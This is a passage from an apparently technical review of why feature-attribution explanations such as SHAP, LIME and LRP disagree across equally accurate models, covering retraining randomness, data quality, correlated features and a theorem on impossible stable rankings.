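Varying the starting weights produced the smallest Rashomon sets but the most disagreement. This is possible because a set's size is only the number of networks that came close to the best accuracy. A hundred near-copies of the bank's first model would form a large set with almost no ambiguity, while the first two models alone have an ambiguity of 20%.

The spread of accuracy explains why the sets differed in size. If the accuracies in a pool follow a bell curve, the best of 100 networks will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as for the starting weights, only about a quarter of the networks will be within 3 points of the best. With a standard deviation of 0.9 points, as for dropout, about four-fifths will be. These shares depend only on how accurate the networks are, not on whether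 they make the same mistakes or use the same features.

The finding applies to comparisons between pools. Within one pool, raising the tolerance adds networks without removing any, so ambiguity cannot fall.

The image collections show the same thing. On Fashion-MNIST, nearly all 100 networks were in the set even at small tolerances, but ambiguity was typically below 20%. On CIFAR-10, the set grew more slowly as the tolerance increased, and ambiguity reached about 50%. Explanations were about as similar at a tolerance of 3 points as at much smaller ones.

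The source of randomness made less difference for images than for tables. Apicella and colleagues suggest, among other reasons, that accidental overlap is more likely for images, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values, compared with a handful for tables. But two random top-10% lists share a tenth of their entries on average, whatever their length, so having more values can't raise the average overlap. The researchers also used different kinds of network for images and tables, so the difference may come from the networks rather than the data.

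### Separating retraining from sampling noise

If an explanation method uses random samples, some of the differences between retrained models' explanations may come from the sampling rather than the retraining. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated the two effects by using one random seed for training and another for choosing the 100 background cases that SHAP uses to fill in absent features. On two small datasets, German Credit and records of 392 people tested for diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more than choosing new background cases did. On two datasets of about 45,000 people, choosing new background cases changed them more.

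The second effect can be large. For a transformer network trained on Give Me Some Credit, one of these two large datasets, two runs of SHAP on the same trained model gave different top features in 43% of comparisons. A study that retrains a model and reruns SHAP with new samples therefore mixes differences caused by retraining with differences caused by sampling.

In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2025) kept the background cases fixed and found that retraining doesn't always change the explanations much. On a dataset of breast tumours, the average SHAP explanations of repeatedly trained networks formed a single cluster. On Adult Income, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, they formed two clusters of similar size, although all the networks were about 85% accurate. Capital gains had a strongly negative attribution in one cluster and a weakly negative one in the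 other. The two clusters appeared in all five random splits of the data, with 200 networks trained on each.

The clusters may not be as different as this suggests. Bensmail reports cosine similarities of 0.90 to 1.00 for these explanations, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The explanations were also averages over many people near the decision boundary, so they don't show how much the explanation changed for any one person.

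### Trees, linear models and networks

A bank's explanations may change more when it switches to a different type of model than when it retrains the same type. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four tree-based models with logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same label. It measured the rank correlation between the SHAP explanations of every pair of models. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement.

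The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The overall rate of 35.4% would therefore have been higher with fewer tree-based models. 77% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, which are the ones a user would look at first. On Adult Income, the top features were typically education, sex and age for logistic regression, and marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, a tree-based model. Someone checking for sex discrimination might therefore investigate the logistic regression model and pass the XGBoost model.

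A smaller comparison included neural networks.

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Substantial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Network and network | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and network | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Tree and network | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Two networks disagreed with each other almost as often as a linear model disagreed with a tree. Model class clearly matters, but retraining a network is enough to produce a lot of disagreement. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the study's main claim that model class drives the disagreement.

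The study's main evidence for that claim is a test in which explanations from XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so a new seed produces the same model with the same explanations. The test therefore doesn't show that retraining has no effect.

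Part of the gap may also come from the explanation method. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and these can fill in absent features in different ways. When it used LIME for every model on five of the datasets, the gap between the two average correlations shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME approximating every model with a linear one, which makes the models look more alike. Either the different SHAP methods or LIME's linear approximation could explain the smaller gap, and the experiment can't separate the two.

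### Does the disagreement persist with unlimited data?

Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem. It states that if the true relationship contains an interaction, tree-based models will always agree more with one another than with linear models, however much data is available. The proof has two main steps:

1. With enough data, any two tree-based models that predict the same labels converge to the same function, so their SHAP values converge too.
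2. A linear model's SHAP value for a feature is its weight times the feature's distance from the mean. This can't depend on any other feature, while a tree's SHAP values can, so the two remain different.

The first step relies on the models agreeing about labels, and the second relies on a formula for their scores. Suppose two models refuse an applicant when the score is at least 0.7, and a and b are warning signs, each equal to 0 or 1. A tree uses the score a × b. A linear model uses 0.6a + 0.3b, which gives 0.9 for both signs, 0.6 for a alone and 0.3 for b alone. The two models make the same decision about every possible applicant, although only the tree's score contains an interaction. For an applicant with both signs and a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are as follows.

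| What the method explains | Tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| The label (1 for a refusal) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| The score | (1/2, 1/2) | (0.6, 0.3) |

The proof doesn't work with either labels or scores alone. If SHAP explains labels, models that always predict the same labels have the same explanations, whatever their type, so there is no gap. If it explains scores, even two trees that always predict the same labels need not have similar explanations, because their scores can differ.

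A corrected theorem would need the stronger assumptions that the scores of the tree-based models converge to a single function and that linear models cannot represent it. Even then, the rank correlation between trees might not reach 1, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two features with almost equal attributions.

The theorem also doesn't explain the results for neural networks. It has an exception for two model classes that can approximate the same functions. Large networks and large collections of trees can both approximate almost any function, so the exception should apply to them, but they disagreed in 48.8% of comparisons.

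The main experiment also doesn't meet the theorem's condition that the models predict the same label for every case, since the five models agreed on only 68% of test cases on average. A SHAP explanation of one case depends on what the model does with other inputs, so we should expect some disagreement between the explanations of models that match on that case but not on others.

### Driving scenes and language models

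Spieker and colleagues looked for the same effect in models that identify which object in a street scene caused a car's action, such as slowing down or turning. The models' input was descriptions of how the objects were positioned and moving relative to one another, rather than raw video. They trained 100 tree-based models and 116 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together. All the tree-based models and 32 of the networks performed within 5% of the best of their type.

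Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical, measures how similarly the models ranked about 40 features. It averaged 0.32 for the tree-based models and 0.07 for the networks. The average rank correlation between pairs of models is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of models, which gives about 0.31 for the tree-based models and 0.04 for the networks. The networks' full rankings were therefore almost unrelated, although the models agreed much better on the few most important features.

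For predictions that identified the correct object, the networks' score doubled to 0.14. This increase may come from comparing fewer networks, rather than from accurate networks reasoning more alike. Random rankings from m networks have an average W of 1/m, which is 0.03 for 32 networks but 0.2 for five, so the score rises automatically when only a few networks get a scene right.

Spieker and colleagues point out that some of these explanations may be equally good. If a person is on the crossing and a ball is rolling into the road, there are two reasons for a car to stop. But a model may also have learned an accidental pattern, and the researchers couldn't use their data to distinguish the two cases.

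Language models also show large differences. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) further trained CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, to tell news from opinion articles. They repeated the training 200 times with different seeds, which affected only the weights of the final classification layers, the order of the articles and dropout. They selected the 100 models with the closest accuracies, between 95.0% and 95.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

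The LRP explanations of different models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.13 for one short news text and 0.38 for another. LRP involves no random sampling, so sampling can't account for these differences. In one example, the explanations for models from two seeds mainly highlighted punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation for a model from a third seed highlighted political nouns such as "government" and "parties". Two texts are too few to estimate how common such differences are, but they show that even models with the same pretraining can have very different explanations.

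A follow-up by the same group, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026), shows that the consistency of explanations across seeds depends on the task. The researchers trained models to sort ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James". The explanations were almost identical across seeds and highlighted the name. When the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, the models still sorted every sentence correctly, but the explanations for sentences without "John" varied more across seeds. Their average correlation with the mean explanation fell to about 0.7, which corresponds to roughly 0.5 between two individual models.

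These sentences contained no word for the explanation to highlight, because the prediction was based on the absence of "John". In a comparison of real texts, explanations were more stable for sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than for sorting news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, which leaves the models fewer ways to classify the texts correctly.

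### Each explanation may be true of its own model

A common reply is that the explanations differ because the models do, not because the explanations are faulty. The bank's first model refuses the applicant because of missed payments and the second because of debt, so giving the same explanation for both would be wrong for at least one of them.

Explanations that differ between equally accurate models can still be useful when the question concerns one particular model. An engineer looking for an error in a deployed model needs to know how that model works. Similarly, an applicant who wants to know what led to a bank's decision needs an explanation of the model the bank used. In both cases the explanation must be faithful to the model, and the disagreement alone can't show whether it is.

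Even a faithful explanation of a model's decision may not help an applicant who wants advice for the future. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of missed payments, while a second, equally accurate model would refuse it because of high debt. If the applicant clears the missed payments but still has a high debt, the first model would now approve the loan. But if the bank has retrained in the meantime and ended up with the second model, it will refuse the loan again. More generally, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, even a faithful attribution depends on which model training happened to produce, and so does any action based on it.

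The reply also fails when researchers use a model to learn about the world. *Position* (2026) describes a genetics experiment with almost equally accurate networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks made different predictions for a different pair of parents. The paper treats a variance above 0.01 in the gradients as a sign that the networks imply different mechanisms. That is a standard deviation of 0.1, about as large as most of the true gradients. When the researchers gave the networks the type of cross that had produced the data, the predictions became much more similar. The original data had left several mechanisms possible, and no explanation of a single network could have revealed which was correct.

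## How does the quality of the data change the explanation?

Small samples, wrong labels and missing values can leave several models equally plausible, as the incomplete data did in the genetics experiment. Poor data can also distort an explanation even when the model stays the same.

### Three effects of poor data

In the bank's credit formula, income's attribution was its weight times the difference between the applicant's income and the average income, or 2 × (40 − 50) = −20.

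Poor data can change the model. Suppose clerks mistyped many incomes, and the bank estimates the weight from these records by linear regression. Random errors weaken the link between recorded income and repayment, so the estimated weight is too small. If the standard deviation is 20 for true incomes and 10 for the errors, the weight is multiplied by 400/(400 + 100) and falls from 2 to 1.6. The same applicant now gets −16.

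Poor data can also change the explanation even when the model stays the same. Suppose the weight of 2 is correct, but an analyst uses the average income at a branch in a wealthy district, which is 70. The attribution becomes 2 × (40 − 70) = −60.

An explanation can be faithful to a model that learned the wrong thing. If an accounting error marked every customer of one branch as a defaulter, a model trained on these records will reject applicants from that branch, and a correct explanation will show that the branch was the reason. Retraining the model with new seeds will probably produce the same explanation each time, so checking for consistency won't reveal the error.

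### Too few examples

A model's measured accuracy depends partly on which cases are in the test set. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ cases is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy of 85%, this is about 3.6 percentage points with 100 cases and 0.36 with 10,000.

Small tests compare models unreliably, even when both models are tested on the same people. If two models disagree about 20% of people, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 4.5 points with 100 people and 0.45 with 10,000. A model that is truly 2 points more accurate would fail to score higher in more than a third of the small tests, but almost never in the large ones. A small dataset therefore leaves more models that could be the most accurate, and these may rely on different features.

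In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) used five public datasets to test how sample size affects SHAP explanations. For each dataset, they chose the best three of 17 types of model and trained them on 16 cases, then 32, and so on up to the full training set. The explanations varied widely below 128 cases and generally became more alike as the number of cases grew.

As the training set grew, the explanations on three of the datasets moved steadily towards the average explanation of the models trained on the most data. Some of this was inevitable, because the larger training sets contained most of the cases used to train those models. The researchers also compared copies of the same model trained on slightly different cases. Agreement between these copies also rose with sample size, but after correction for multiple tests the trend was statistically significant only on COMPAS.

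The figure of 128 is not a general threshold. Explanations agreed early for one dataset, on students, which has only 100 cases but whose models were at least 96% accurate. German Credit has 1,000 cases, but its models predicted hardly better than chance and their explanations showed no clear convergence. Some models trained on very few cases agreed closely but predicted badly, so agreement doesn't prove that there is enough data. The study included no neural networks.

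A large dataset can still contain few examples of a rare outcome. If 1% of 10,000 borrowers defaulted, the bank has only 100 defaults to learn from. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tested the effect of uneven outcomes with 30 models and artificial data in which features within a group were strongly correlated. The models' rankings were unstable for 7 of 20 pairs of features when both outcomes were equally common, and for 19 when one outcome was three times as common as the other.

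### Wrong labels

A label is the answer recorded for a training example, such as whether a borrower defaulted. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy. It argues that label noise raises the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that are nearly as accurate as the best one.

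1. **Noise raises the variance of the loss.** Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of borrowers, and someone flips 20% of the labels at random. The model now appears wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases. The variance of a loss that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise is $p(1-p)$, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that random flips always raise it for models that do better than chance.
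2. **Higher variance makes it harder to generalise.** They prove an upper limit on how far a good model's true error $L$ can exceed its training error $\hat L$:

$$L(f) - \hat L(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $|R|$ is the number of models in the Rashomon set, $\sigma^2$ is the highest variance among them, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. When the limit is higher, the gap can be larger, but it isn't necessarily.

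3. **Analysts respond by choosing simpler models.** The evidence is a simulation. On four datasets, the depth of decision tree that performed best in cross-validation fell as the researchers added noise. No human analysts took part.
4. **Simpler classes have higher Rashomon ratios.** The researchers prove this for complete decision trees under assumptions about the features and the quality of the trees' predictions. Calculations for trees and linear models on 19 datasets showed the same pattern.

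A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more good models. If a class shrinks from a million models to 1,000 and the number of good ones falls from 1,000 to 100, the ratio rises from 0.1% to 10%.

Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to explanations because it kept the model class fixed. When the researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees of depth 4 rose on average. The good trees' predictions also differed more from one another on most datasets, although the proof covers only an upper limit on this difference.

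The bank example shows why the Rashomon set can grow. A second model with a true error of 15% appears wrong in 29% of cases after the flips, so the gap between its error and the first model's shrinks from 5 points to 3. With a tolerance of 4 points, the second model now belongs to the set. Semenova and colleagues didn't measure explanations, so their results don't show how much explanations change.

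Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) did measure them in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, using artificial data generated by known rules. In some datasets, the label depended on only one of two features. The table shows how much importance a decision tree gave each feature when the two were uncorrelated.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Relevant feature | Irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
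| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 72% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.61 |

When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the tree was less accurate but still used only the relevant feature. When half were wrong, the labels were random and the tree learned accidental patterns. An explanation that names the irrelevant feature is then faithful to the tree.

Ayad and colleagues compared six explanation methods on such trees and on trees for a rule that needs both features. Noise had the greatest effect on Tree Interpreter, which divides a prediction into contributions from the splits on a case's path through the tree. It had the least effect on LIME and a similar method that fits a simple model near each case. But these two methods gave both features similar scores even when one was irrelevant. If a method tends to divide credit evenly, noise is unlikely to change its scores much, so its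 stability is weak evidence of accuracy.

The study also compares explanations of a learned tree with the rule that generated the data. A mismatch can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong about the tree or that the tree learned the wrong rule.

### Errors in the input features

The noise in that study affected only labels. Random errors in the features, by contrast, act like a penalty on large weights in linear regression, which is why mistyped incomes reduced the bank's weight on income from 2 to 1.6. These errors can also change the order of the reasons. If an accurately recorded feature has an attribution of −18, it ranks below income when income gets −20 but above it when income gets −16.

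A dataset may also contain features that are unrelated to the outcome. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added such features, retrained the models and measured what share of the total SHAP attribution went to the original features. That share was consistently higher for cases where the model had low epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from limited knowledge rather than chance. Attribution to an unrelated feature isn't necessarily a SHAP error, since the retrained model may actually use that feature.

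### Missing values

Missing values reduce the information available for training, and different models handle the gaps differently. Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, using records of 568 patients with blood in their urine, 201 of whom had bladder cancer. They removed 10%, 20% and 30% of the values at random and tracked the ten most important features under several models.

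The table compares LGBM, which combines many decision trees, with CACTUS, the researchers' own method. It shows how many of the original top ten features stayed in the top ten after the researchers removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the values.

| Patients | LGBM | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| All 568 | 6, 7, 6 | 9, 8, 9 |
| 438 men | 6, 6, 7 | 9, 7, 9 |
| 130 women | 6, 5, 6 | 8, 7, 7 |

CACTUS kept more of its original features than LGBM in every comparison, but neither method's list got steadily worse as more values were removed. For LGBM, removing 10% of the values changed the list about as much as removing 30%. This suggests several features had similar importance, so even a small change to the data could reorder them. Retraining on different samples of complete data would show how much of the change comes from missing values.

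The two methods also measure importance differently. CACTUS scores each feature separately, by how differently its values are distributed in patients with and without cancer. LGBM's scores depend on which other features its trees have already used, so a small change in one tree can shift importance between features that carry similar information. Part of CACTUS's advantage may therefore come from its simpler measure of importance.

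*Preservation of Feature Stability in Machine Learning under Data Uncertainty* (Capała, Tworek and Sousa, 2024), an earlier study by members of the same group, found that no method was the most stable on all 15 datasets. With half of the values missing, every method's importance scores were so unstable that the researchers left them out of the comparison. On one dataset with about 102,000 records and only four features, standard tree methods were stable with up to 20% of values missing, while the forerunner of CACTUS did poorly.

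Both studies removed values at random, but in a hospital, a missing test often means the doctor saw no reason to order it. A model can then learn that a missing result predicts good health, which may be true in that hospital but not in one that tests everybody.

Analysts often fill gaps in data with estimates, which is called imputation. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compared several imputation methods in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* and found that the choice of method could change the Shapley values. The method that gave the most accurate predictions did not always give the Shapley values closest to those from complete data, so an analyst who chooses a method by predictive accuracy alone may get a worse explanation.

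### Wrong labels for concepts

Some models have explanations built in, and these depend on labels too. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has a grey back, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. Someone has to label the concepts in the training images. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped labels in a set of photographs covering 200 species and 112 concepts.

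| Labels flipped | Concepts predicted correctly | Species predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

The seemingly small fall in concept accuracy raises the average number of wrong concepts per photograph from about 4 to 16. Wrong concept labels alone did almost as much damage as wrong labels for both concepts and species.

The errors were concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, the model predicted these concepts correctly only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all among the vulnerable 23%.

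Rare concepts may be especially vulnerable to labeling errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show a certain concept. Flipping a fifth of the labels in each group leaves 40 correct "yes" labels and adds 190 false ones, so only 17% of the "yes" labels are right. For a concept present in half of the photographs, 80% would be right.

The explanations changed as well. The species predictor is linear, so its weights show how much each concept counts. For one species of sparrow, the order of the main concepts stayed largely the same with 20% of labels flipped, but with 40% flipped, informative concepts lost weight and irrelevant ones gained it. Even when the researchers corrected every concept by hand, the model trained with 40% of labels flipped identified only 53.1% of species, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels. The weights would still accurately describe how the model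 combines its concepts, but the model had learned the wrong combination. The concept names had also become less reliable, so a high score for "grey back" was weaker evidence of a grey back.

### Poor background data for an unchanged model

Several of these studies retrain the model, so they can't show how much the data used by the explanation method matters. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a single fixed neural network that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. They drew 100 background samples of each size, from 100 to 1,000 patients, and recomputed the SHAP values each time.

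When the samples grew from 100 to 1,000 patients, the variance of the SHAP values fell by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature. Theory predicts a factor of about 10. The feature rankings also became more stable, but they still varied with 1,000 patients. At every sample size, the most and least important features varied less in rank than those in between.

A larger sample doesn't help if it represents the wrong people. *RelShap* (2026) notes that which background data is used hardly matters if it has the same distribution as the training data, but that heavily skewed or manipulated data can distort SHAP explanations substantially. About 9% of the intensive-care patients died, so a random background of 100 would include only about nine deaths. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) recommends balancing the two outcomes. But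 balancing also changes the baseline, because the explanation then compares each patient with a group in which death is much more common.

Imputation can distort the background as well. In the fraud model with two warning signs, the Shapley values with independent drawing were 1/6 for a and 1/2 for b. Suppose the background customers come from a branch that doesn't record b, and an analyst fills in the overall average of b, 1/3, for each of them. Background customers with sign a then get a score of 1/3, although every real customer scores either 0 or 1. The Shapley values become 2/9 and 5/9, and adding more customers from this branch would not correct them.

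### Which defects would more data cure?

More data reduces random error but not bias, which is error in a consistent direction. For an estimate based on the average of $n$ cases,

$$\text{mean squared error} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \text{bias}^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single case's contribution. In the bank's formula, a background person's income contributes with a standard deviation of 2 × 20 = 40 points. With 100 representative people, the mean squared error of the income attribution is 1,600/100 = 16. With 10,000 people from the wealthy branch, the random part is only 0.16, but the bias of −40 adds 1,600.

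Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, found the same problem in data from several sites that recorded different features. They kept the model fixed and estimated how much each feature contributed to its accuracy. On clinical data, filling in the missing features and using all the sites could give a larger error than using one small but complete site. Their method uses the incomplete records without filling them in. On real data, it reduced the error to between a third and a seventh of the single-site error.

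More data can in principle compensate for random label flips, but the amount needed rises quickly with the share of labels flipped. If a share ρ of labels flips, the apparent difference between two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, so an analyst needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many cases to detect it. That is 2.8 times as many with 20% of labels flipped and 25 times as many with 40%.

| Defect | Would more data of the same kind help? |
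|---|---|
| Too few training cases | Yes |
| Labels flipped at random | Yes, but it may take many more cases |
| Labels wrong in a consistent way | No |
| Values missing at random | Usually, if imputation adds no bias |
| Values missing for a reason | Not by itself |
| Random errors in a feature | No, the weight becomes more precise but stays too small |
| Small background sample | Yes, and without retraining the model |
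| Unrepresentative background sample | No |

No amount of data, however good, can separate two models that have exactly the same true error.

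## What does feature importance mean when features overlap?

Models can have exactly the same error while using different copies of the same information. Suppose a bank stores each applicant's income twice, once from tax records (x₁) and once from payroll records (x₂), and the two figures always match. The bank could use x₁, x₂ or their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, as a credit score. Each applicant gets the same score from all three models, so no test on the bank's data can distinguish the models.

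If an applicant's income is $10,000 above average, all three models give the applicant a score 10 points above average. SHAP with independent drawing attributes all 10 points to the tax records for the model x₁, all 10 to the payroll records for x₂, and 5 to each for the average of the two. The attributions differ even though all three models are linear and easy to read.

### Importance to the model and importance in the world

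An engineer may want to know what happens if the payroll system breaks down. The scores will be wrong if the model uses x₂ but unaffected if it uses x₁. The engineer is asking about importance to the model, so 100/0 and 0/100 are correct answers for two different models. A researcher who wants to know whether income predicts repayment is asking about importance in the world, so it doesn't matter which column a model uses.

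SHAP has two rules for filling in absent features, and each suits one of these two questions. Independent drawing picks values for the tax records without regard to a known payroll income. Under conditional drawing, the payroll income fully determines the tax records, and vice versa, so whichever column enters first gets all 10 points and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each column 5 points, no matter how the model uses them.

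| Model | Independent drawing | Conditional drawing |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (10, 0) | (5, 5) |
| x₂ | (0, 10) | (5, 5) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

If the two records have a correlation of ρ instead of matching exactly, conditional drawing still gives credit to the unused column. Suppose the model is x₁, both columns follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the applicant is $x_1$ and $x_2$ above average in them. Knowing only $x_2$, we expect the tax income to be $\rho x_2$ above average, so

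$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\,\rho x_2, \qquad \phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac12\,\rho x_2$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and both incomes 10 above average, the used column gets 5.5 points and the unused one 4.5.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) recommends independent drawing for explaining a particular model and conditional drawing for learning about the data, as does *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024). Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on the health records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index, which the model didn't use, got no credit with independent drawing but some with conditional drawing.

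*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers it misleading to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that such credit can help expose a proxy, for example when a bank leaves race out of its model but keeps the applicant's neighbourhood. Specialists also disagree about which rule should be the default. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend independent drawing for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues prefer conditional drawing for managing financial risk.

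Chen and colleagues tested the two rules on loans from the website LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking from independent drawing. This was inevitable because, in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the score by exactly the attribution that independent drawing gives it. The test therefore confirms only that independent drawing describes the model. Conditional drawing did better at finding which genes drive a simulated drug response, where the aim is to learn about the data rather than the model.

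Conditional drawing describes correlations, though, which don't show what causes what. In an experiment in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025), only one of two features determined the outcome. When the other was a perfect copy, each got half the credit, although their combined importance stayed the same at every level of correlation. Averaging many results doesn't solve this problem. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) averaged a standard importance score for tree-based models over 1,000 simulations. When some features were more strongly correlated than others, features with no effect on the outcome got the highest scores.

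*Null importance* (2026) concludes that whether a feature is important depends on the question, the process that produced the data, and the algorithm. The bank's two income columns never differ, so the data cannot show which one matters more in the world.

### A proof that no ranking can meet three demands

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, turns the problem of overlapping features into a theorem. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value, and considers three properties:

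- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
- A ranking is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, where attributions have to add up to a total.)

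The premise is that two equally good models, $f$ and $f'$, rank a pair of features in opposite orders:

$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$$

The theorem states that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes that such a ranking exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Because the ranking is complete, it places either j above k or k above j. Suppose it places j above k.
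2. Because it is stable, it also places j above k for $f'$.
3. Because it is faithful to $f'$, it must place k above j, which contradicts step 2.
4. If it places k above j instead, the same argument with $f$ in place of $f'$ gives a contradiction.

The bank's models x₁ and x₂ are an example of $f$ and $f'$. A ranking that puts tax records first is wrong about x₂, and one that puts payroll records first is wrong about x₁. Giving up completeness allows the ranking to leave the two tied. A method called DASH can produce such a tie by averaging the attributions of many retrained models.

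Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The core result needs no assumption beyond the premise. Other results in the paper, including its formula for boosted trees, also depend on assumptions about how models train, and Lean cannot check whether real models satisfy them.

Most of the theorem's substance is in its premise that models can rank a pair of features in opposite orders. The proof doesn't use correlation, which matters only because it makes opposite rankings likely. One model that reverses a pair is enough to rule out a stable ranking, even if a million others agree, so the theorem doesn't show how often rankings change in practice.

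### When do real networks meet the premise?

Two features are interchangeable if swapping their columns leaves the statistics of the data unchanged. If the first feature is more important in a network, swapping the connections from the two inputs produces a network that is just as accurate on average, but in which the second feature is more important. Random starting weights normally don't favour either input, so each feature is equally likely to be the more important one after training. The exceptions are when both features are exactly equally important, when training involves no randomness, and when the training method treats the two inputs differently.

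A small calculation shows how this happens and why it may matter little. Suppose a network has one linear unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the bank's two identical income columns, and it gives correct outputs whenever the weights add up to 1. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. If they start at 0.03 and −0.01, they end at 0.52 and 0.48. If the starting values are swapped, they end at 0.48 and 0.52. The ranking has reversed, but the credit has moved by only four percentage points, and a penalty on large weights would shrink even this difference. The theorem treats this reversal the same as one from 100/0 to 0/100.

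Conditional drawing doesn't always avoid the premise. It gives identical columns equal attributions, but when the correlation is 0.9, it gives x₁ 5.5 points and x₂ 4.5 for a model that outputs x₁, and the reverse for a model that outputs x₂.

Real features are rarely interchangeable, so the size of the gap between them matters. If $\Delta$ is the average difference between two features' attributions over many retrained models, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, then the share of models that reverse the usual order is approximately

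$$\text{flip rate} \approx \Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one standard deviation gives 16%, and a gap of two gives 2%. Caraker and colleagues checked this on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, using boosted trees. The formula fitted well for larger gaps, but where the gap was less than half a standard deviation, it predicted a flip rate of 40% and the actual average was 18%.

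High correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In data on breast tumours, perimeter and area measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance had a flip rate of 2%. In a set of 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable, even age and length of credit history, which had a correlation of 0.86.

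The paper gives conflicting evidence on how much two features' true effects must differ before their importance ranking is stable. In one experiment with a correlation of 0.9, pairs kept swapping ranks until one feature's true effect was nearly twice the other's. In another with the same correlation, the swapping stopped once one effect was about 20% larger.

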